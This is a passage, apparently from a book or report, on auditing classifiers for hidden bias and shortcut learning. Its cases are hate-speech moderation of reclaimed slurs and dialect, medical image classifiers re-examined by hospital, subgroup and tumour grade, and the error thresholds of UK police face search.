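Wang and Song treat a model's reasons as stated criteria, not as an account of its inner workings. Such reasons can suggest what to test next, but a changed label is stronger evidence because the auditor knows exactly which word in the input changed.

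### Reclaimed slurs

Swapping the group doesn't work for reclaimed slurs, because a slur refers to one group and often has no equivalent for the others. The auditor has to keep the word and vary how the writer uses it.

The four classifiers originally tested with HateCheck were right on 18.5% to 39.5% of reclaimed slurs, but on at least 98% of harmless swearing. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, suggest that training data contains enough harmless swearing for a model to learn it, but too few friendly uses of slurs.

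*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested newer systems on 300 real and constructed posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. The audit covered four general language models, four models built for moderation, and Google's older scoring service, Perspective API.

They measured agreement with the annotators' majority using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

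κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a system and the annotators agree on 60% of posts and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.2. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best, Llama 3, reached only 0.04. WildGuard, one of the moderation models, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so labeling every post "reclaimed" would have been right that often, and only two systems ever did better.

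Part of the disagreement may arise because the annotators were told to assume that the writer belonged to the group, while the basic prompt for the models left this out. A second prompt included this instruction and defined both kinds of use. It improved the results for several models but worsened them for Llama 3 and WildChat. No system reached good agreement under either prompt.

The improvements could be misleading too. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, estimates the probability that a text breaks a written policy. When Chance and Chang added a line saying that reclaimed language is allowed, the average probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model wrongly flagged fewer reclaimed uses largely because it flagged fewer texts overall, which risks missing more real abuse.

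The definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Words from the prompt, such as "reclamatory", became prominent even in explanations of why a slur was derogatory. An explanation that repeats the policy's wording is poor evidence that the model applied the policy, though it may reassure a reviewer.

The sample is small, and several of the models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are old by late 2026. WildGuard is designed to screen requests to chatbots, so its result mainly shows what can happen when a platform uses a model for another task.

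### Dialect

People rarely state their group in a post, but their grammar and spelling may reveal it. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The human labels also contained this bias, and annotators were less likely to label a tweet offensive after learning its likely dialect. A classifier that copied the bias would therefore have scored higher on a held-out test that used the original labels.

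*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested a widely used toxicity classifier based on BERT and found that its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard American English, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high. These are ratios of average scores, so the number of posts a platform would wrongly remove depends on the score at which it removes posts.

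*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested language models on pairs of tweets with the same intended meaning, one of which was in African American English. The models associated that version with more negative stereotypes, and the difference grew when both versions were presented together. An audit that presents one text at a time may therefore underestimate the bias in a system that ranks people against each other.

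Changing only the group named in a text does not show how a classifier treats that group's dialect. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gave two language models the same tasks, either in standard English from a user who said he was Black or in African American English. The statement made the models refuse more often, while the dialect reduced refusals to nearly zero. The experiment shows that stated identity and dialect can have opposite effects, although it measured written replies rather than labels, and the researchers wrote the dialect instruction with a language model's help.

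Differences between languages can be larger still. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at separating hateful statements from harmless look-alikes. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best and worst languages grew.

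They also found that if an auditor reports only false positives, the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated. A system that recognises almost no abuse in a language will rarely flag harmless posts in it, but it also won't protect speakers of that language from abuse.

### What matched inputs miss

A matched-input audit tests only the cues that somebody thought to swap. HateCheck covers seven groups, one at a time, so it does not test abuse aimed at Black women in particular. Röttger and colleagues suggest that future tests could also cover hate more specific to one group, such as misogynistic tropes. They warn that a good result shows only that the classifier lacks a particular weakness.

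Some hate speech names no group, so there is no word to swap. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services with five million queries. All five missed hateful messages that used coded language, and the services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They also over-flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that condemned hate, so Wang and Song's reassuring result on over-flagging can't be extended to commercial services.

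The comparison also misses errors that affect every version equally. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 HateCheck sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it. The errors were spread evenly across the groups, so the excess error was close to zero, but people who answer abuse by quoting it would still lose their posts.

Dialect is difficult to test because rewriting a sentence in another dialect changes several words, the grammar and perhaps the tone, so an auditor cannot tell which change altered the label. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) partly addresses this by keeping only examples that annotators found natural and on which the models' predictions were stable. Across six models, grammar triggered a preference for standard English most strongly, especially double negatives such as "ain't nobody". A test that only swaps "Black people" for "immigrants" would miss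 this preference because it leaves the grammar unchanged.

In other cases the words are identical but the right answers differ. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of a message telling a 13-year-old not to tell their mother about "our chats". It could come from an unknown adult, or from an older sibling planning a surprise present. A classifier that receives only the message has to treat both cases alike, so it will be wrong about one of them.

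## Medical image classifiers re-examined after good results

Changing one fact about a patient in an X-ray is harder than swapping one word in a sentence, so researchers who study medical images tend to use the variation already in hospital archives. They take a model or dataset with good published results, group the images by something the classifier was not meant to use, such as the hospital, the scanner, a treatment the patient has already received, or a related condition, and score each group separately. If the classifier relies on a shortcut, its score usually drops in the groups where the shortcut doesn't help.

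Most of these studies report an AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. The AUC depends on which patients are compared, so a classifier can have a high AUC on a mixed collection and a much lower one within each part of it.

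### A pneumonia detector that could recognise hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) reported an early case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, which they used for external validation (testing on data from a place or time that supplied none of the training data).

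Zech and colleagues found that a rule using only the hospital, and not the X-ray itself, had an AUC of 0.861, not far below the classifier's 0.931. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of X-rays had the label "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at NIH. If we pick one X-ray with pneumonia and one without from the combined test set, the pneumonia case comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH about 73% of the time. The rule scores every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, so it ranks all those pairs correctly. It also gets half credit for the quarter of pairs that come from a single hospital, which brings its calculated AUC to about 0.86.

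A network trained to identify the hospital from an image was right on more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark the patient's left or right side were a strong clue, but the network could also identify the hospital from most small regions of an image without them. Training at a single hospital would not remove the problem. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards without error, and the two departments used different makes of scanner and had different rates of pneumonia.

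To test whether unequal rates of pneumonia increased reliance on the shortcut, the researchers built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on the joint test and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the joint test and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is good evidence that the unequal rates caused the difference, because the researchers changed only the rates.

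However, the network did no worse in Indiana, where it scored 0.815, than within the hospitals that supplied its training data. It scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH alone. Comparisons between hospitals had inflated the original score of 0.931. Indiana also had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 95% confidence interval for the score there runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

### Collapsed lungs and hidden subgroups

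In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space around a lung and the lung collapses. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is plainly visible on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) re-examined a public copy of a well-known network trained on the NIH X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain.

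The radiologist then checked the collapsed lungs in the test set for drains and found them in 80% of cases. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, close to the published figure, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The patients without drains are the ones who need the diagnosis, because the others are already being treated and an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found in two datasets that confidence was higher when a drain was present, even among patients labeled as having no collapsed lung. Cases with drains might have larger, more obvious collapses, but the result in these patients is harder to explain by the size of the collapse.

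Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for data in which one label covers several unmarked subgroups. A classifier can do badly on a subgroup without relying on a shortcut. A network for detecting hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and caught 98.1% of fractures, but it caught only 90.0% of subtle ones, which made up 6% of the total. Doctors would most want a second opinion on subtle fractures.

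The researchers tried three ways of finding such subgroups. Experts can list them in advance and label the test images, but they may miss an important one. Experts can also review the classifier's mistakes, as the radiologist did, but they may overlook a rare pattern. Finally, a program can group images that the network represents similarly and compare error rates between the groups. This worked for the drains, which appeared in 17% of the collapsed lungs in a high-error group and 84% of those in a low-error group. It did not separate the subgroups usefully in a collection of bone X-rays.

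*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) also points out that splitting results by recorded facts such as age or sex cannot reveal failures tied to image properties that no clinical record contains. The problem persists in models newer than the networks of the 2010s. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that good averages in these models can hide a collapse in performance on particular diagnoses.

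### COVID-19 X-rays from two sources

In 2020 many teams announced networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Several teams had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a network using 408 positive X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and negative X-rays from the NIH. The network did very well on held-out images but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

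They also edited the images. When they pasted the left-or-right marker from a positive X-ray onto a negative one, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect.

DeGrave and colleagues expected fewer shortcuts in the Spanish data, where both kinds of image came from one region. But networks trained on that data also did well on held-out images and poorly on images from elsewhere. External validation can miss shortcuts too, because some work everywhere. For example, a network can recognise a patient's sex at both the original hospital and a new one. If more men than women have the disease at both, using sex to predict it will raise the network's scores at both.

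Later work suggests that careful collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four COVID-19 collections for two shortcuts, image sharpness and contrast. It found both in the collection that computer scientists assembled and neither in the three that medical professionals curated. Those three may still contain other shortcuts.

### Predicting a mutation from the company it keeps

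The largest recent re-examination concerns cancer. Doctors choose many cancer drugs by testing the tumour for biomarkers, measurable features such as a mutation in a particular gene. These tests take time, money and tissue. Laboratories already routinely make a slide from almost every tumour, using a thin slice of tissue dyed pink and purple. Developers have trained networks to predict biomarkers from pictures of these slides. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) examined such networks using data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer (cancer of the lining of the womb).

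Their clearest example is BRAF, a gene whose mutated form drives some colorectal cancers. A network can predict the mutation without detecting any of its effects. Some colorectal tumours have microsatellite instability (MSI), meaning their cells can no longer repair certain DNA copying errors, which build up in short repeated stretches called microsatellites. These tumours tend to look different under a microscope. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* (Popa, Șiancu and colleagues, 2026) reports that they often contain many immune cells and a lot of mucus.

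BRAF mutations are common in tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), which often contain many immune cells and a lot of mucus. A network trained to predict BRAF mutations therefore scores better, both in training and on held-out slides, by detecting immune cells and mucus, whether or not the mutation has anything to do with them.

This can work well. Suppose, for example, that 150 of 1,000 colorectal tumours have MSI and 125 have a BRAF mutation.

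| | BRAF mutation | No BRAF mutation |
|---|---|---|
| MSI | 75 | 75 |
| No MSI | 50 | 800 |

A network that detects only MSI gives every tumour in the top row a high score and every tumour in the bottom row a low one. Its AUC for predicting BRAF is about 0.76. But if we test it on the top row alone, all 150 tumours have the same score, so its AUC is 0.5, and the same happens in the bottom row. The overall AUC does not show that the network contains no information about BRAF beyond the tumour's MSI status.

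Dawood and colleagues ran this kind of test on real networks by dividing patients into strata, or subgroups that share some other feature. They also used permutation tests, which shuffle the data many times to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce. In their replies to reviewers, published in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* (2026), they say that the AUC for BRAF dropped substantially among patients with the same MSI status, and that the AUC for MSI also dropped among patients with the same BRAF status.

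Confusing MSI with a BRAF mutation could lead to the wrong treatment. Tumours with high MSI often respond to drugs that release the immune system's brakes, such as pembrolizumab. Doctors treat the common BRAF mutation by combining drugs that block the BRAF protein with other drugs. In the invented example, the network would wrongly predict a BRAF mutation in 75 patients with MSI and miss it in 50 patients without MSI.

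### Accuracy within tumour grades

The networks also relied on tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tumour looks under a microscope. The table gives AUCs from the researchers' replies for two other biomarkers. One is a mutation in TP53, a gene that normally helps stop damaged cells from dividing. The other is the oestrogen receptor, a protein that doctors use to judge whether hormone treatment is likely to work.

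| Biomarker and patients | All grades together | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|
| TP53, breast cancer | 0.84 | about 0.73 |
| Oestrogen receptor, breast cancer, White patients only | 0.85 | 0.66 (grade 1) |
| TP53, endometrial cancer, collection used for training | 0.83 | 0.77 (high grade) |
| TP53, endometrial cancer, outside collection | 0.61 | 0.53 (high grade) |

The second row comes from a check on whether differences between racial groups could explain the drops. The drops remained when the researchers used only White patients, so demographics are unlikely to be the main cause.

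One reviewer asked whether the particular networks caused the problem. The researchers then added models built on TITAN, a network pretrained on 330,000 slides paired with pathology reports, and trained some of them to predict all the biomarkers at once. Accuracy still fell within strata, so neither a larger network nor joint training solved the problem.

Performance could also drop within a grade without a shortcut. Tumours of the same grade resemble each other more, so they would be harder to tell apart even for a network that detected the mutation's real effects. If a TP53 mutation itself makes a tumour look more abnormal, holding grade fixed removes some of the real signal along with the shortcut. For the TP53 result in breast cancer, the researchers also trained a separate model within each grade, so each model had fewer examples to learn from.

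Results from outside collections are harder to explain in this way. One TP53 model had an AUC of 0.70 on high-grade endometrial tumours in the collection used for training and 0.36 on high-grade tumours from elsewhere, which is worse than guessing. The researchers attribute this to TP53 mutations being more frequent in high-grade tumours in the first collection and less frequent in the second. That explanation seems incomplete, because an AUC doesn't depend on how common the mutation is, and all of these tumours were high-grade. Other features linked to TP53 may have differed between the collections, or the outside one may have had too few cases for a stable estimate.

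### How much the network adds to a pathologist's grade

Dawood and colleagues also compared the networks with a predictor that used only the grade. For certain biomarkers, the networks scored just over 80% and grade alone scored about 75%, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*. These are probably AUCs written as percentages, since AUC is the study's main measure.

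For these biomarkers, the network adds only about five points to what the hospital could predict from the grade, which pathologists already record. A reader who saw only the first figure would compare it with 50% for guessing and conclude that the network had found a lot of information about the biomarker in the slide. Any developer could easily make the comparison with grade, because it needs one extra column of data and no new images.

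The researchers say that such networks can still support triage, which means deciding which patients to test first, or provide supplementary information, as long as a molecular test confirms the result. They also suggest using them in drug research and when too little tissue is left for other tests. One reviewer doubted that doctors would accept a 90% accurate prediction when a standard laboratory test can give the answer directly, and the researchers agreed that the networks should not replace such tests in routine care.

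The case for triage is better for MSI than for BRAF. Popa and colleagues reviewed 30 studies and found the strongest evidence for MSI, which visibly affects the tissue. They found BRAF only moderately predictable, often through features associated with MSI. *H&E-based MSI/MMR testing with AI in colorectal cancer* (2025) tested an MSI tool on 3,576 slides from 1,243 patients at three British institutions. The tool gave a definite result for 86.55% of slides, and its overall agreement with standard testing was 93.83%.

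A confirming test catches errors only in the patients who get it. If a hospital used the network in the invented example to choose tumours for BRAF testing, it would test the 150 with MSI and catch all 75 false positives. It would not test the 50 patients with a BRAF mutation but no MSI, so their false negatives would go undetected. The safety of triage therefore depends mostly on the false negative rate within each stratum, which an overall AUC does not provide.

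### Race and sex in medical images

Radiologists can see drains or metal tokens in an X-ray if they know about them, but they generally cannot tell a patient's race from one. Neural networks can, which has raised concern about hidden bias. This concern involves three separate claims: that an image reveals the patient's race or sex, that a diagnostic classifier uses this information, and that this use harms patients.

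The evidence for the first claim is strong. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for chest X-rays, including X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data. It was 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

The researchers then tested possible explanations one at a time. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the diagnoses on file reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Removing information about bone density from the X-rays left the AUC for identifying Black patients at about 0.95. In most cases, one-ninth of the image worked almost as well as all of it. The researchers couldn't identify what the networks were detecting, so a developer would not know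 what to remove from the images.

This does not hold for every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less accurately and did not predict it well at new institutions. The race predictions seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

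*Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues, 2025) found that networks could identify sex and race from brain scans in three collections, although the test sets contained only 17 to 39 Black people each. To find the source of this information, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI* (Avci, Achara and colleagues, 2026), separated each scan into the shape of the brain and the contrast produced by the scanner's settings. On the three collections together, networks given only the shape had a balanced accuracy of 96% for sex and 93% for race, compared with 78% and 68% for networks given only the contrast. In a new collection, accuracy from contrast mostly fell towards chance. Standardising scanners would therefore leave most of the information about sex and race in place, and removing the shape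 could remove signs of disease.

### From revealing an attribute to using it

Gichoya and colleagues' networks predicted race because the researchers trained them to. A network trained to find pneumonia might ignore the information these networks used, and the researchers did not test whether it does.

Achara and colleagues tested directly whether networks trained to recognise Alzheimer's disease use a person's sex or race, with a method much like the one used to make the Waterbirds pictures. In the training set, one sex supplied most of the Alzheimer's scans and the other most of the healthy ones. The test set reversed this pattern. Performance was significantly lower than for networks whose training and test sets had the same mix. Performance also fell when they skewed the data by race, but by less. They had too few scans from Black people to create as strong an imbalance, and they say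 that firmer evidence would require more Black subjects.

The researchers also checked whether the brain regions that became more important after skewed training were the ones that help a network identify sex or race. For one type of network, the rank correlations were 0.85 and 0.59 in the two experiments on sex and 0.32 in the one on race. Part of this overlap arises because the researchers subtracted the same baseline from both sides of the comparison. When they allowed for that, only three of the six results across two types of network were statistically significant. So networks can use sex, and probably race, as a shortcut when it helps them fit the training data, but the experiments don't show how often this happens with data that nobody has skewed.

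*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines classifiers on ordinary chest X-rays, skin images and eye images, including six X-ray datasets from around the world. It reports that disease classifiers use demographic shortcuts. Correcting for these shortcuts could make the results fairer on data like the training data, but the improvement often did not carry over to new hospitals. A hospital that buys a classifier with good fairness results would therefore need to measure the error rates again on its own patients.

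### Unequal errors and harm to patients

Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier work by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues in which chest X-ray classifiers wrongly labelled Black and female patients healthy more often than White and male patients. Such an error could delay treatment. Gichoya and colleagues add that a shortage of these patients in the training data does not fully explain the racial gaps.

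Even a measured gap between groups may not come from how the classifier treats them. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* warns that groups can differ in which conditions they have. If women in a collection have more of the hard-to-see conditions, a classifier will make more mistakes about women even if it treats every condition the same way in both sexes. To avoid this, the study gave every group the same mix of conditions and labels, much as matched templates do for hate speech.

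None of these studies followed patients to see whether wrong labels changed their care. The researchers tested the classifiers on stored images, often years after the patients had been treated. A doctor who sees both the X-ray and the patient may catch an error or may accept the classifier's label. Evidence of harm has to come from systems in use, such as the sepsis scores and health-cost scores that hospitals have used to decide which patients get attention.

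## Police face search: bias that appears at one setting

The AUC figures in the medical studies summarize performance across all thresholds. A system in use runs at one threshold, where its error rates can look quite different. The face search that British police use is a well-documented case because an independent laboratory published its error rates by group at five thresholds.

### How a search becomes a yes or no

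Police who have a picture of an unknown suspect can search for the face in the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million pictures of people in custody. Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025), a briefing from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Software from Cognitec scores each stored face by its similarity to the suspect's and returns a list of the best candidates.

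A ranking alone can't produce the answer "no match", because some stored face is always the most similar. If the suspect has never been arrested, every candidate on the list is the wrong person, and the search has the same flaw as the cat-and-dog classifier given a toaster. A threshold fixes this by removing every candidate that scores below it. If no candidates are left, the answer is "no match".

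A false positive occurs when a search for someone who isn't in the database still returns a candidate. A false negative occurs when a search for someone who is in the database fails to return the right picture.

The pictures that police submit are uncontrolled inputs. The Home Office lists security cameras, mobile phones, dashcams, doorbells and social media as typical sources, and nobody chose the angle, distance or lighting with a face search in mind. Computer Weekly reports that many of the stored custody pictures from Scotland have too low a resolution for searching. It also cites a former biometrics commissioner's estimate that police hold several million of the database's pictures unlawfully. Police should have deleted these pictures, and the people in them can turn up as false candidates.

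### The laboratory test

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the Cognitec software for the Home Office. The 401 volunteers were actors and extras from agencies, plus police cadets under 18. Photographers took custody-style pictures of them with a phone and with an ordinary camera, and nearly all the volunteers also took selfies.

The laboratory added one picture of each volunteer to about 180,000 real custody pictures, with roughly 30,000 from each combination of two sexes and three ethnic groups. It then ran 3,513 searches with the volunteers' other pictures. For another 3,914 searches, it left the volunteer's picture out of the database, so any candidate above the threshold was a false positive.

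With no threshold, the top match was right in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. In two of the other three, the right picture came second, and in the third the software couldn't process the face. Accuracy was almost identical in every group, so this test alone would have shown no bias. But the database contained a correct match for every search, so the test didn't cover what happens when there isn't one.

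The table shows what happened when the laboratory applied a threshold. The last six columns give false positive rates.

| Threshold | True match found | Everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
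| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

At a threshold of 0.90, there were no false positives for anyone, so there was no gap between groups. At 0.80, the software found 99% of true matches, but a search for a Black woman who wasn't in the database returned a stranger about one time in ten. The software evidently gives higher similarity scores to pairs of different Black women than to pairs of different White men. This difference shows up in the error rates only when the threshold is low enough for more than a few of those scores to exceed it.

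The 5.5% rate for Black people is an average of 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. Someone who split the results only by ethnicity would wrongly conclude that Black men faced a high risk at this setting. Splitting only by sex gives 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men, which hides the 0.1% rate for White women. The rate also differed by age, at 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

### How many errors stand behind each rate

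The White rate of 0.04% probably comes from an error in a single search. If the 168 White volunteers had the average number of pictures each, they account for about 1,640 of the 3,914 searches, and one error in 1,640 is 0.06%. The laboratory could have reached 0.04% by averaging each person's error rate, since one error for a volunteer with about 15 pictures would then give that figure. The standard error, which measures sampling uncertainty, is also 0.04%, as it would be if all the errors involved one person.

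With one error in 1,640 independent searches, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The measured rate for Black people would be about 19 times that, so the gap is real. But the ratio of about 140 between 5.5% and 0.04% is unreliable, because one more error in the White group would roughly halve it.

The searches weren't independent, because each volunteer appears in about ten of them. The 60 Black women account for about 590 searches and 58 false positives, more than half of the false positives in the test. If those searches had been independent, the standard error of their 9.9% false positive rate would be about 1.2 percentage points. The laboratory reports 2.6 points, so the 590 searches carry about as much information as 130 independent ones. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 15%, and even its lower end is far above the rate for Black men.

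### From volunteers to security cameras

Police pictures are usually worse than those of the volunteers. The photographers retook phone pictures that were out of focus or showed closed eyes, and the laboratory cropped the pictures so that the eyes were about 200 pixels apart. The laboratory warns that picture quality can change the scores of both true and false matches, so a threshold may need adjusting for the pictures in use. A threshold of 0.80 on these pictures may not be equivalent to 0.80 on a frame from a security camera.

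The test database was also about a hundredth of the size of the real one. If f is the chance that one stored stranger passes the threshold, the chance that at least one of N strangers passes is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

when the comparisons are independent. On this simple model, a false positive rate of 0.2% against 180,000 pictures becomes about 19% against 19 million. The true figure could be well off in either direction, partly because the real database holds several pictures of many people. Still, a clean result at 0.90 on the small database is no guarantee of one on the large database.

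Real searches produce leads far less often than 3,510 times out of 3,513. In 2023–24 Police Scotland searched the database with 3,813 pictures and got 57 leads, or 1.5%, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *joint assurance review retrospective facial search* (2025). Many of the people in those pictures may never have been in custody, in which case an empty list was the right answer. The low figure therefore doesn't measure the software's accuracy, but it shows how many searches may have no true match, and those are the searches that can produce false positives.

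### The threshold goes up and comes down again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, citing police documents, that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the order ended the following month.

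Out of every 100 searches, 42 that used to return a list of candidates now returned nothing. The reported figures don't show how many of those 42 lists contained the right person. In the laboratory, raising the setting from 0.80 to 0.90 removed about 7% of the true matches. If the same held for police pictures, at most about 4 of the 42 lost lists would have contained the right person, and the rest only strangers. But a blurred picture lowers the score of a true match too, so the forces may have lost many more good leads. They could find out by rerunning old searches in which other evidence later identified the suspect.

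Wilding and Boffey say that the Home Office and the police council refused to disclose the threshold now in use. But according to a Home Office briefing, the software found the true match in over 99% of the test searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's table, that rate is consistent with settings of about 0.80 or lower, where the gap between groups was plain, but not with 0.85 or 0.90. In the same briefing, the Home Office describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

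The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, didn't know about the bias either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (5 December 2025), the ICO said it had found out only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police, and called this disappointing.

### Human review

The Home Office's main reply is that people make the decisions, not the software. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks the result, and police have to look for other evidence before they act. The Home Office says these safeguards existed before the test and that police have since reissued the guidance.

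The laboratory tested only the software, so its report doesn't show how well reviewers catch false candidates. Their task is hard because the software picks the most similar faces from millions. They may also come to expect it to be right. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for White people and 1,000 for Black women at a threshold of 0.80, and 300 in each group have a true match in the database. At the rates the laboratory measured, nearly all of the lists returned for White people would include the right person. For Black women, about 69 of 367 lists, or 19%, would contain only strangers. An officer who had mostly searched for White people could easily trust the lists for Black women too much.

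By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, although Wilding and Boffey point out that nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a false match. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and it published its findings in November 2026. CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, summarises them in *Facial recognition technology* (2026). Officers sometimes relied too heavily on a possible match without enough other checks. Police didn't always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. The absence of reported wrongful arrests is therefore weaker evidence that none occurred.

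The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026. Of these, 74% returned at least one possible match, which would have given reviewers roughly 216,000 candidate lists to check. The searches averaged about 24,000 a month, close to the Home Office's figure for the national database, so most were probably searches of that database. If so, the higher threshold of 2024 had not been restored.

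### The replacement

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia and planned to trial it in early 2026. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that the National Physical Laboratory tested this algorithm too, and that it has settings that give high accuracy with no significant variation between groups. The inspectors still found in November 2026 that the algorithm in use was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, so the old software probably ran at least some of the searches they examined.

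The new algorithm may well be better, but the assurance applies only at certain settings. The old software also showed no significant gap in false positives at settings of 0.85 and above, but police complaints ended the attempt to use a stricter setting. The Home Office says police can consider changing the new system's settings as a matter of operational policy. A finding of "no significant variation" also depends on the size of the test, because a test with few volunteers can miss a modest gap.

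Regulators have become more active. The ICO's *why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its live face recognition, which scans passers-by, after finding possible accuracy and bias risks. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the ICO's audits of five forces led to 107 recommendations. Compliance was worse for searches of stored pictures than for live scanning, according to *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026).

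The government announced a new law and an independent oversight body in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked who will judge whether a system works well enough and how national technical standards will be developed. Both questions apply to the choice of threshold.

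### Gender Shades and the American tests

Concern about face software and race goes back at least to *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that label a face male or female. The worst program was wrong about 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while no program was wrong about more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. As in the British test, the largest errors appeared only when the researchers split the results by sex and skin colour together. These programs chose between two labels and didn't identify anyone, so the figures don't measure how often a police search returns a stranger.

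*Gender Shades* prompted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to start measuring differences between groups in 2019, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. In NIST's figures for Cognitec, the rate at which the software matched two different people fell from 1.9% for a 2018 version to 0.5% for one submitted in 2024 among West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors. The police database uses a version from 2020, and Cognitec says that several later upgrades have greatly reduced the bias. A software update could therefore have prevented some of the harm.

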